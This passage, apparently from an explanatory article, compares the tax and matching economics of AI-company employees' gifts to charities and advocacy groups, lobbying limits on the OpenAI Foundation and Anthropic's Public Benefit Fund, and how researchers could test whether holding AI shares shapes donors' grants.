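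Suppose an Anthropic employee has $100 in shares to give, and a tax deduction would save them $35. If they give the shares to a 501(c)(3) charity and the company matches the gift three for one, the charity gets $400 and the employee is $65 worse off. A gift to a 501(c)(4) advocacy group earns no deduction. If the match covers only 501(c)(3) charities, the advocacy group gets $100 and the employee is $100 worse off.

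For each dollar the gift cost the employee, the charity would receive $6.15 and the advocacy group would receive one dollar. The employee would prefer the advocacy group only if they believed it did more than six times as much good with each dollar. That threshold would be about three times with a one-for-one match and about one and a half times with no match, so a match restricted to charities would matter much more than the deduction.

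Donor-advised funds also favor established charities. The charities that run these funds cannot pay for election campaigns, and if they give to a 501(c)(4), they have to monitor how it spends the money. Most would rather give to another charity. Food banks, universities and research institutes can accept grants easily, but a new organization of displaced workers might need months of legal work first.

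Charities can do some lobbying. Under the numerical test, a hundred charities with budgets of $17 million each could together spend $100 million a year on it, but they would have to spend the remaining $1.6 billion on other things. A patron who relied on charities of that size would pay for about $16 of research and services for every dollar of lobbying.

Berger noted that the OpenAI Foundation is still technically a public charity, but he suspects it will eventually become a private foundation. It would then generally have to spend 5% of its assets a year, or about $8.4 billion on assets of $167 billion, and it would owe tax on anything it spent on lobbying. The change could therefore greatly increase its grants while making it a slightly worse sponsor of political work.

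Private foundations also generally cannot own more than 20% of a company's voting shares, and OpenAI said in October 2025 that the foundation's stake was about 26%. If the limit applied, the foundation might have to sell some of its shares. It would then depend a little less on OpenAI's success but could find it harder to keep control of the company.

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund avoids most of these rules, so its ban on lobbying is the company's own choice. Anthropic itself gave Public First Action $40 million, which Canelakes classes as policy spending rather than charity. The company can therefore keep funding the policies it prefers, while an independent group cannot use the fund's shares to lobby for different ones.

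### Whether exposure changes what donors fund

These documents don't show whether owning AI shares makes a donor refuse a grant. A charity's tax return lists the groups it paid, but not those it turned down or why. Historians could argue in detail about the Garland Fund's influence on the NAACP only because both left minutes and letters, which scholars read decades later.

Many of the new gifts will be even harder to trace. A charity that runs donor-advised funds reports the grants it makes but isn't required to say which donor recommended each one. An LLC doesn't have to publish its grants. Tax returns also become public late. The OpenAI Foundation's figures for December 2025, for example, became public only a year afterward.

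A tax return also doesn't show why a foundation gave little. The OpenAI Foundation may have granted little in 2025 because it had few staff, held shares it could not easily sell, or wanted to keep a large stake in OpenAI. It may have chosen medical research over worker organizing because it sincerely believes that curing Alzheimer's disease does more good.

Anthropic's lockups offer a better test of whether a conflict of interest is holding donors back. Many employees will be able to sell their shares in the spring of 2027, and the cofounders may have to wait until that autumn to sell most of theirs. Researchers could ask donors to disclose their gifts and holdings, then compare what the same people fund before and after they sell. If the conflict is holding them back, donors should become more willing to support a tax on automated work once they have sold most of their Anthropic shares.

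The comparison would still be imperfect, because people who sell early may already trust the company less. Researchers could partly correct for this by comparing employees whose lockups end on different dates that they didn't choose. The donors would also have to agree to take part, and those most worried about appearing self-interested might be the most likely to refuse.
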